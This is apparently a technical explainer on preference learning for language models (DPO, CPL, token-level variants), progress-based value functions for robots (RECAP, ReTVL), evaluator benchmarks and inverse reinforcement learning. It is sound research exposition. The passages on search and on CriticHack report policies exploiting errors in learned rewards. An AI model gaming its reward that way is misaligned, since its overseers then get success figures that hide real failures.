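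With limited data, the policy may put most of its probability on actions that nobody compared. Suppose a person prefers action a to action b, and a third action c never appears in the data. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for a, b and c fits this preference as well as one with 2%, 1% and 97%, because a is twice as probable as b in both. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a factor λ below 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 52% under the first policy and 17% under the second, so training favours the first. With this change, the formula no longer matches the regret model exactly.

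CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from MetaWorld, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward to the preferences and then runs reinforcement learning on the recordings. With one comparison per segment, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact positions, and about equally well when it received camera images. Comparing every segment with every other gave CPL a clearer lead. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, because CPL trains only a policy network, while P-IQL also needs networks for the reward, Q and V.

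The preferences in these tests came from a trained agent's Q-function, so they followed the regret model by construction. The researchers also used human preferences for simulated walking robots, with 100 comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset:

| Dataset | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, replay | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
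| Hopper, expert | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

The Preference Transformer also learns a reward before running reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on the Walker replay data because a single person had labelled it using rules planned in advance, so the labels may not reflect regret. In all four cases, CPL needed a separate model to predict the person's choices and label many more pairs.

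### Direct preference optimisation

Before direct preference optimisation (DPO), language-model developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between answers, then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the supervised fine-tuned model. DPO replaces both stages with one supervised loss.

DPO first treats a whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action. The log-ratio identity for the soft-optimal policy then gives the reward as

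r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference model. Computing Z(x) exactly would require scoring every possible answer, but it is the same for two answers to one prompt and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

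As an example, take two three-word answers that begin with the same word, with β = 0.5. The table gives log(π/π_ref) for each word, before multiplying by β:

| Answer | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The difference between the totals is 1.5, and multiplying by β gives 0.75. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is σ(0.75) = 0.68. The next training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. If the model had favored the rejected answer by the same margin, the weight would have been 0.68. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model's output degenerate.

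### Values for single words

In 2024, *From r to Q* showed that the same loss can be interpreted word by word. By the telescoping sum, an answer's total reward is the sum of its words' log-ratios plus V(s₀), which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO's word-level log-ratios are therefore soft advantages for the reward it implicitly learned. In the example, they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 for the preferred answer and 0.1, −0.35 and −0.05 for the rejected one.

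This interpretation holds whether people compare rewards or regret, since the two models make the same predictions for complete answers to the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single action, the whole answer.

A single preference reveals little about individual words. The loss in the example would be the same if the third words differed by 1.3 and the second words by only 0.2. Unlimited comparisons would, in principle, determine the probability of every complete answer, and therefore of each next word. In practice, the model has to learn which words matter from other pairs with similar mistakes.

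Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about a job offer with a salary of $38,000. When the researchers changed the salary in the summary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, the log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors. The result is promising because the model had received preferences only for whole summaries, but it comes from a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

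The telescoping sum also makes it simpler to search for a good answer. Some systems train a separate value function to decide which partial answers to extend. If a DPO model is soft-optimal, its log-probabilities already include these values, so searching for the most probable text also finds text with the highest sum of penalised reward and remaining value. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised win rates by 10–15% over keeping one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

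### What the reference policy contributes

The reference policy lets DPO measure how much training has changed an answer's probability instead of how probable the answer is. Suppose the reference policy gave the preferred answer in the example a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −9, perhaps because the preferred answer contains rarer words. The trained model's log-probabilities are −11.1 and −9.6. Dropping the reference from the formula changes the predicted preference from 0.68 to σ(0.5 × (−11.1 + 9.6)) = 0.32. The loss would push the model harder to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one, even though the model had already moved in the right direction.

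CPL can omit the reference policy more easily because the segments it compares have equal length. Omitting a uniform reference lowers the score of every step by the same amount, so the effect cancels when two segments have the same number of steps. It doesn't cancel when answers differ in length, which puts the longer answer at a disadvantage.

DPO can make preferred answers less probable because of its reference model. Developers often create this model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and text sampled from it becomes less probable on average as the policy moves away from it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers both fell during training while the gap between them widened. When they skipped fine-tuning, the log-ratios of preferred answers stayed above zero. They warn that the lost probability goes to answers outside the data, which could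 cause overfitting.

When developers don't have the model that generated the answers being compared, Rafailov and colleagues recommend approximating it by fine-tuning a reference model on the preferred answers.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

DPO's log-ratios can also serve as a reward model for ranking new answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare such implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and the same Bradley–Terry loss. These are the average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

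| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

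The implicit models had the most trouble with familiar meanings in unfamiliar wording. In a simpler test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using four ways to agree and four ways to disagree. On paraphrases of these answers, the explicit models were always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

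Suppose, for example, that training teaches a model to prefer the one-word answer "yes" to "no". The difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so if the internal representations stay fixed, training changes only the logits of these two words. The logits for "sure" and "nope" don't change, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one to the other. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen one-word answers stays at exactly 50% in this setting. With longer answers, raising the probability of one word in a context can lower the probability of its synonyms, so a paraphrase of a good answer may get a lower reward. An explicit reward model avoids this if it represents "yes" and "sure" similarly, because raising the reward for one then also raises it for the other.

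Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never produced a correct route. This is possible because a log-ratio measures relative change. With β = 0.5, a reward lead of 0.75 only requires a correct answer to become exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as probable relative to an incorrect one, and it may still be extremely improbable. Removing the reference didn't explain the gap between implicit and explicit models either.

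The identity between log-ratios and advantages applies to a policy that is soft-optimal for the intended reward, so these results don't contradict it. They suggest that a policy trained on limited preferences can be far from that optimum when the wording is new, even if it ranks its training data perfectly. Razin and colleagues scored only whole answers, so they didn't measure errors in the values of single words. They also didn't settle why the implicit models did better when moving from chat to mathematics and code.

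### Preferences at every word

DPO's loss depends only on each answer's total log-ratio. Two earlier methods, TDPO and TIS-DPO, mainly change how the loss distributes this whole-answer signal over the words. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the Bradley–Terry model at every position. Its method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), compares the t-th word of the preferred answer with the t-th word of the rejected one, each given the words before it in its own answer.

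After the answers diverge, these words belong to different states, so the values of the states no longer cancel. In one version, TBPO-Q, each word's score is its Q-value under the reference policy, which equals the log-ratio plus β log Z(s). The predicted preference at position t is therefore

σ(log-ratio of y_w's word − log-ratio of y_l's word + β log Z(s_w) − β log Z(s_l))

where s_w and s_l are the two states. In the three-word example, the second words follow the same first word, so the Z terms cancel and the prediction is σ(0.3 + 0.35) = 66%. The third words have log-ratios of 0.05 and −0.05, which alone would give 52%. If β log Z is 0.6 higher for the preferred answer at that point, the prediction rises to 67%. The correction prevents training from crediting the third word with a lead that the second word had already created.

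TBPO-Q trains a small additional network to estimate log Z. TBPO-A scores words by their advantage under the reference policy, and this replaces log Z with the KL divergence between the reference and the trained policy. Both versions value a word as if the reference policy will write the rest of the answer, whereas DPO's soft advantages value it as if the soft-optimal policy will.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two language models on preferences between chat answers and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These are the average scores:

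| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TBPO-Q scored higher than DPO with both Mistral (39.3% vs. 34.9%) and Llama (78.9% vs. 74.2%). BPO, which applies the same family of loss functions to whole answers, did slightly worse than DPO, so the improvement probably comes from the word-level comparisons. In a test on 200 conversations about helpfulness and safety, TBPO also had the highest win rates and the shortest answers, so a bias toward long answers is unlikely to explain its results.

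The word-level model is still a rough approximation of how people judge answers. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the probabilities at each position to get the probability of preferring one partial answer to another, as if the better answer had to win at every word. Two evenly matched two-word answers would each win with probability 0.25, so the two probabilities add up to only 0.5. Inserting one extra word near the beginning also shifts every later comparison, and the loss ignores any words beyond the length of the shorter answer.

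The benchmarks measure the trained policy's quality, not whether its word-level values are correct. TBPO-Q assumes preferences depend on how good the resulting text is likely to be, while TBPO-A assumes they depend on how good each choice was, given the text so far. The two versions scored within about 0.2 points of each other on both models, so these results give little reason to favour either assumption.

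## Learning values from progress through a demonstration

Preferences require a person to compare attempts, but a successful demonstration can be labelled from elapsed time alone, without human judgement. For step t of a recording with T steps, the fraction completed is t/T and the time left is T − t. Robotics researchers use these two numbers as labels to train many value functions.

### When the time left is a value

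Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the task is done, and γ = 1. The return from step t of a successful recording is then −(T − t), the negative of the number of steps left. A network trained to predict this return from the state learns the average return from that state, which is its value under the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator wastes no steps, this is also the optimal value.

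Real demonstrators waste steps. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of RynnValue, which predicts the seconds left until completion. Its training targets come from timestamps, so they include the demonstrator's pauses. Giving every step the same penalty can also be wrong, since a step that scratches the table then counts the same as any other.

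Keeping only successful recordings can make a risky route look better than a safe one. Suppose a shortcut finishes the task in two steps half the time and breaks the object the other half, while a safe route always takes four steps. In the successful recordings, the shortcut always takes two steps and the safe route takes four, so the shortcut looks better.

The fraction completed is further from a value because it depends on the past. If a fast demonstrator reaches some state in 4 steps and finishes in another 4, the label is 0.5. If a slow one takes 12 steps to reach the same state and also finishes in another 4, the label is 0.75, even though the time left is the same. The fraction is a rescaled value, 1 + V/T, only when all recordings have the same length T. The fraction is still attractive because it puts short and long tasks on the same scale.

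### One state with two labels

Suppose a person operating a robot arm grips an object at step 4 of 10, drops it, and grips it again at step 7:

| Step | Situation | Fraction completed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gripper next to the object | 0.3 | 7 |
| 4 | Object in the gripper | 0.4 | 6 |
| 5 | Object falls | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | Gripper next to the object | 0.6 | 4 |
| 7 | Object in the gripper | 0.7 | 3 |

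The label rises by 0.1 at every step, including the drop, so a program that used these labels as potentials for reward shaping would reward the drop.

The scores a network learns from these labels depend on its input. If the input is only the current image, the network must give both grips the same score. Minimizing the squared error gives 0.55 for holding the object and 0.45 for being next to it, so the score correctly falls at the drop. But if the input is the whole video so far, the network can fit every label by counting frames, and its score then keeps rising through the drop.

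Removing the history can also be a mistake. If the task is to press a button twice, the scene may look the same before each press, even though the robot has made progress in between. The two moments are different states because the first press changes what remains to be done.

The average time left over the two grips is 4.5 steps, while someone who never drops the object would need 3. TD learning on this one recording would give 6. The recording shows one drop in two grips, so TD learning treats each grip as having a 50% chance of a drop. At that rate, the robot drops the object once on average, adding 3 steps. With many recordings of the same demonstrator, the averages would approach the TD answer.

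### VIP, GVL and ReWiND

VIP (value-implicit pre-training, 2023) is one of three well-known designs that make it harder for a model to substitute elapsed time for progress. It trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers, then measures value by the distance between the current image and an image of the goal, so the same image gets the same score whenever it occurs. Liang and colleagues point out that this distance can count a necessary detour, like pulling the arm back for a better grip, as lost progress.

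GVL (2025) needs no training. It shuffles the frames of a video and prompts an existing vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to estimate how complete the task is in each frame. If the frames were in order, the model could output rising numbers without using the images. GVL also introduced the field's most common test, value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely the scores on a successful video follow the frames' original order, with 1 being a perfect score.

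ReWiND (2025) creates artificial setbacks by playing part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards. If the video runs to step 6 of 10 and back to step 3, the progress labels rise to 0.6 and fall back to 0.3. ReWiND gives a position marker only to the first frame, so that the network can't infer the time from frame numbers. However, real setbacks don't look like rewound successes. For example, a rewound grip shows the gripper setting the object down neatly, whereas a dropped object falls.

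### How RECAP turns outcomes into returns

RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, learns from failed attempts as well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how people judge each attempt on several quality criteria, which the researchers combine into one label of success or failure. The label determines the rewards:

- −1 for every step before the last
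- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C_fail, a large penalty, for the last step of a failed one

The success label is a sparse reward, and Amin and colleagues call it one. RECAP therefore learns from a reward signal, unlike methods such as CSIL++, which take their reward from a cloned policy. But on a successful demonstration, RECAP's returns equal the time-left labels, and the failed attempts correct the bias toward risky shortcuts.

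The returns are divided by the length of the task's longest episode, which puts the values between −1 and 0. If the longest episode has 1,000 steps, a successful attempt with 600 steps left gets −0.6. Failed attempts get values near the bottom of the range.

The value model is a vision-language model with a 670-million-parameter backbone. It receives the camera images and the instruction, and assigns probabilities to 201 possible ranges of the return. Training raises the probability of the range that contains the actual return, and the value is the mean of the predicted distribution. Because the model is trained without TD learning, its values estimate the returns of the mixture of human operators and earlier robot policies that produced the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function trained off-policy could do better, but they found this approach simple and highly reliable.

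### Advantages as an input to the policy

RECAP then computes the advantage of each action by adding the rewards over the next 50 steps to the value at the end of those steps, then subtracting the value at the start. If the longest episode is 1,000 steps, the rewards over 50 steps sum to −0.05. If the value rises from −0.60 to −0.52, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.52 + 0.60 = 0.03, because the robot is 30 steps further along than expected. If the robot stands still and the value stays at −0.60, the advantage is −0.05.

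A value function learned from progress can show where a failure began. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a blog post about the method, gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, because the robot picked it up at the wrong angle. A good value function gives a lower value when the robot grips the portafilter badly, well before the insertion fails.

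RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they set it so that only about 10% count. RECAP adds this label to the policy's input as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns by supervised training on all the actions. When the robot works on its own, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

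Bayes' rule shows what this does:

π(a|s, positive) = π_ref(a|s) × P(positive|s,a) / P(positive|s)

Here the reference policy is the mixture that produced the data. Suppose it goes left or right equally often at a fork. Going left is marked positive 60% of the time, and going right 20%. Overall, 40% of choices are marked positive, so the policy goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75 when its input is "positive".

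The log-ratio between the policies with and without the mark is thus the logarithm of how often the action is positive relative to the average. Unlike the advantage of a soft-optimal policy, it does not depend on how far an action exceeds the threshold, so an action that saves one second counts as much as one that saves ten if both exceed it.

Raising the ratio to a power can sharpen the policy. A power of 2 would raise the probability of going left to 90%. Amin and colleagues use powers of about 1.5 to 2.5 where sharpening helps, because high powers can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

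### The role of human corrections

During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake. RECAP marks every action in a correction as positive, whatever the value model predicts. Like PVP, it assumes that the expert always acts well. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the task and does little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts to refine the rest.

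Corrections may also distort the values. If an expert rescues an attempt and it counts as a success, the robot's mistake just before the rescue gets a good return. The value model then overestimates how well the robot would do in that situation without help.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues first trained the value model and policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of each task and ran one or more rounds of practice. In each round, the robot attempted the task, people labelled the outcomes, and the researchers retrained both models, starting from their pretrained versions.

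Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised completions per hour by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Completions per hour fell after the first round but improved about twofold in the second. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

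Amin, Aniceto and colleagues added an experiment in the version they published in 2026. The robot folded T-shirts and shorts less well when they trained it only on demonstrations and corrections, without its unaided attempts. This supports their view that corrections alone aren't enough.

These results are strong evidence that the whole system works, but weaker evidence about the value model. When the policy was trained from the same data and value model using weighted behavioural cloning or the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, it did far worse on T-shirts and shorts, so performance depends heavily on how the policy uses the advantages. The main comparisons never replace the value model, so they don't show how accurate it has to be.

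### Marking the moment of a retry

Like the other time labels, returns can keep rising during a mistake. If the attempt in the grip example counts as a success, its returns at steps 4 to 7 are −6, −5, −4 and −3, despite the drop. Averaging over many recordings may correct this. Amin and colleagues show a folding episode in which the predicted value falls when an arm crumples the shirt, but small mistakes are easy to miss.

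Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask people to mark the moment when a demonstrator starts to correct a mistake. People agree on this moment more easily than on when the mistake began or when the recovery was complete. Their method, ReTVL, trains the value model to score frames shortly before and after the mark higher than frames immediately around it. It compares pairs of frames using the Bradley–Terry logistic loss and gives more weight to pairs close to the mark. Frames away from the retries keep their t/T labels, and the last frame of a failed attempt gets 0.

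In the grip example, a mark at step 6 would train the model to assign a higher value to holding the object at steps 4 and 7 than to reaching for it at step 6. The frames near the mark have no t/T labels that could counteract this.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 30 annotated recordings per task for training and 20 for testing. They compared it with three other value models. TOPReward asks a vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true". Robometer learns from progress labels, rewound videos and preferences between attempts. The third was their own version of RECAP's value model. The last two columns show how often each model scored the retry lower than the moments before the mistake and after the recovery:

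| Value model | VOC | Lower than before the mistake | Lower than after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 33% | 92% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 9% | 83% |
| RECAP's value model | 0.985 | 30% | 85% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74% | 97% |

Robometer followed the order of successful videos most closely but was the worst at detecting mistakes. A model whose score only rises with time would do well in the first and last columns and fail in the middle one. However, the comparison favours ReTVL because it is the only model trained on retry marks, and the test measures the pattern that its loss trains it to produce. RECAP's original value model also had far more training data than the version tested here.

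Better evidence comes from the policies, which Qin and colleagues trained by weighted behavioural cloning on demonstrations of mixed quality, giving more weight to actions followed by a larger rise in value. Average success over 20 trials per task was 41% with equal weights, 63% with weights from their version of RECAP's value model and 80% with weights from ReTVL's. Actions that people had identified as mistakes got an average weight of 0.54 with RECAP's values and 0.11 with ReTVL's.

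The pairwise comparisons seem necessary. When Qin and colleagues instead added dips to the t/T labels by hand, the model scored the retry below the earlier moments only 49% of the time. They also warn that some retries don't follow the assumed pattern, for example when the correction fails.

### What evaluators can rank, and what they miss

Liang and colleagues' survey, from November 2026, covers 114 methods that use pretrained models to evaluate robots. Some estimate whether the task is done or how far along it is, while others compare attempts or predict the remaining time or return. The survey's benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies. Annotators recorded when the robot achieved each part of a task and when it lost that progress, so the reference score can fall as well as rise.

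Of the 27 evaluators tested, the best ranked whole attempts well. When attempts at the same task ended at different levels of completion, GPT-6.1 Sol, Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The top tenth of attempts according to GPT-6.1 Sol, Robometer or RoboReward contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

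The scores during an attempt were much less accurate. In this table, the middle column measures agreement with the true ranking of final outcomes, where 1 is perfect. The last column is the F1 score for detecting losses of progress, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the losses and raises few false alarms:

| Evaluator | VOC | Ranking of outcomes | Detecting losses (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
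| Elapsed time alone | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

A model that only tracks elapsed time gets a perfect VOC, so a high VOC is weak evidence that a model understands the task. In attempts where the robot lost progress or never finished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the whole video, it found 24% of the losses of progress, and 74% of the losses it reported were real. When it compared two frames at a time, it found 36%, but only 33% of the losses it reported were real.

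Placing an object in the wrong spot was especially hard to detect. General-purpose models responded much more often to drops than to wrong placements, probably because a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. In one video, a robot knocked over a shelf while putting books back, and two of nine evaluators gave a higher final score than before the shelf fell. None of the evaluators could report that the camera view didn't show enough to judge.

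However, a value function shouldn't always follow the state of the task. Liang and colleagues note that the expected return can stay high after a setback if the robot is likely to recover. In the grip example, the robot loses its grip completely when it drops the object, but this sets it back only three steps. For models that predict time or returns, the benchmark therefore checks only whether the score moves in the right direction.

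*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the problem of history more directly, with 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks for two-armed robots. In one test, a successful video plays forwards and then backwards. A perfect score is 100, and a model that only follows elapsed time gets 0. TOPReward, using a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 94 on the forward videos but 25 on this test. The 4-billion-parameter version of RynnValue, whose training suppresses cues about elapsed time, scored 82. But on tasks where the robot returns to similar-looking scenes, such as pressing a button twice, RynnValue scored −24 and TOPReward 91. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96 and 90 on the two tests, so a model can use history without just counting time. Its prompt told it to remember completed steps and to lower its estimate after a setback.

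Every model still had difficulty scoring recoveries. Liu and colleagues recorded a robot making a mistake and then carrying on, correcting it, or trying and failing to correct it. A model passed only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage, and the best model passed 39% of the time. Several models' scores rose during an attempted correction but often didn't fall when it failed.

### Training a policy against a frozen evaluator

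An evaluator only has to rank attempts correctly to pick the best one. Reinforcement learning requires more of the evaluator, because the policy changes in whatever way raises its score, including ways that exploit the evaluator's errors. CriticHack, a 2026 benchmark described by Liang and colleagues, showed that training a policy against a frozen learned reward can increase both successes and failures in which the robot handles the wrong object. Both can rise if the robot fails to do anything useful less often, so success rates alone would not reveal the increase in wrong-object failures.

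RECAP keeps updating its value model. People label new attempts in every round, so if the model overrates some behaviour that leads to failure, the next round's returns can correct the error.

Another safeguard is to keep the task reward and use the frozen evaluator only as a potential. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, did this on 40 simulated tasks from the four LIBERO suites, setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, as the shaping theorem requires. These are the success rates after a fixed amount of training, averaged over five runs:

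| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Adding Robometer lowered success on two of the four suites. The drop on Spatial is small compared with the variation between runs, but the 10-point drop on Goal is less likely to be noise. The theorem guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same, so learning can still slow down. If an evaluator's score rises when the robot drops an object, the robot gets a reward immediately and loses it only later. Training may end before the policy learns to account for that loss.

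Event2Reward, Nie and colleagues' evaluator, learns from t/T labels on clean successes and from marked stalls, setbacks and recoveries in other attempts. If a cup slips back onto the table, the label only has to show that progress fell, not how much remains. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, average success on three insertion tasks was 23.3% with the task reward alone, 37.8% with Robometer and 60.0% with Event2Reward. Robometer helped here, though it had hurt performance in some of the simulations.

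The time labels were still useful. When Nie and colleagues continued training an evaluator on the marked events alone, it ordered the moments around setbacks correctly 59% of the time, compared with 54% for the combination of marked events and time labels and 42% for time labels alone. But its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, too little to guide a policy. The combination's scores varied by 0.51 and led to the fastest learning on all four tasks compared.

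## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns a value function indirectly, by first inferring the expert's reward and then planning with it to get values and a policy. The main argument for inferring the reward first is that it describes only the task, while values and advantages also depend on the environment. If the environment changes, an agent can use the same reward to compute new values. But this assumes that IRL has found the right reward, and the data are usually consistent with many rewards.

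### How the algorithms proceed

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an optimal controller's behaviour reveals the costs it minimises. It also summarises Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, which assumes a finite number of states, a deterministic expert and a reward that depends only on the state. The algorithm first finds the rewards that would make the expert's policy optimal. These always include constant rewards, so it then uses linear programming to pick the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.

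Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for experts who sometimes act suboptimally. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the now standard version. Many policies may collect the same feature totals as the expert on average, and the method picks the one whose actions are most random. This policy turns out to be soft-optimal for some set of feature weights, which the algorithm finds as follows:

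1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for the resulting reward.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert collects more of than this policy does, and lower the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the totals match.

Suppose the expert goes left at a fork 80% of the time, "went left" is the only feature, and β = 1. With a weight of 0, the policy goes left half the time. The difference between the expert's and the policy's frequencies is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so a step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.3 and the policy's probability of going left to 57%. With more steps, the weight approaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which equals the difference between the two advantages under the even reference.

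At a single fork, step 2 takes one formula, but in a long task it requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. This inner loop is why IRL takes so much computation.

Adversarial methods shorten the loop by improving the policy only a little between reward updates. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. The probability it assigns to "expert" has a special form:

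D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a trained score. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s), the score plus an entropy bonus. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than D = ½, so f must equal the log of the expert's policy, which is the expert's soft advantage. Without further restrictions, AIRL therefore learns a quantity that behavioural cloning gives directly, although AIRL's learner has also trained in the environment. IQ-Learn avoids the alternation by searching over Q-functions.

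### Any value function fits a known policy

Log-ratios leave the values of states open, and IRL inherits the problem. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a known policy, we can choose any function V, and exactly one reward then makes that policy soft-optimal with V as its value function:

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

(They use an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy, but the algebra is the same.) The corridor, with the coin toss as reference and β = 0.1, shows how different these rewards can be. The first column of rewards uses the true soft values, and the second uses values of 0 for the start and 5 for the middle:

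| Square and action | Reward with true values | Reward with arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|
| Start, go | 0 | −4.46 |
| Start, wait | 0 | −0.08 |
| Middle, go | 1 | 5.05 |
| Middle, wait | 0 | 0.40 |

Under the second reward function, the agent receives a reward of −4.46 for its first step toward the goal, but the resulting policy is still the same, with identical action probabilities.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n unknowns, one value per state.

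*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the rewards that fit an expert's behavior and selects one by convention, using a least-squares rule. This makes the estimate well defined but provides no evidence about what the expert wanted. Bayesian IRL instead assigns a probability to each reward that fits. Gleave and Toyer note that researchers had applied it only to fairly simple environments.

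Experts who always take the best action reveal even less. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

### What further data can settle

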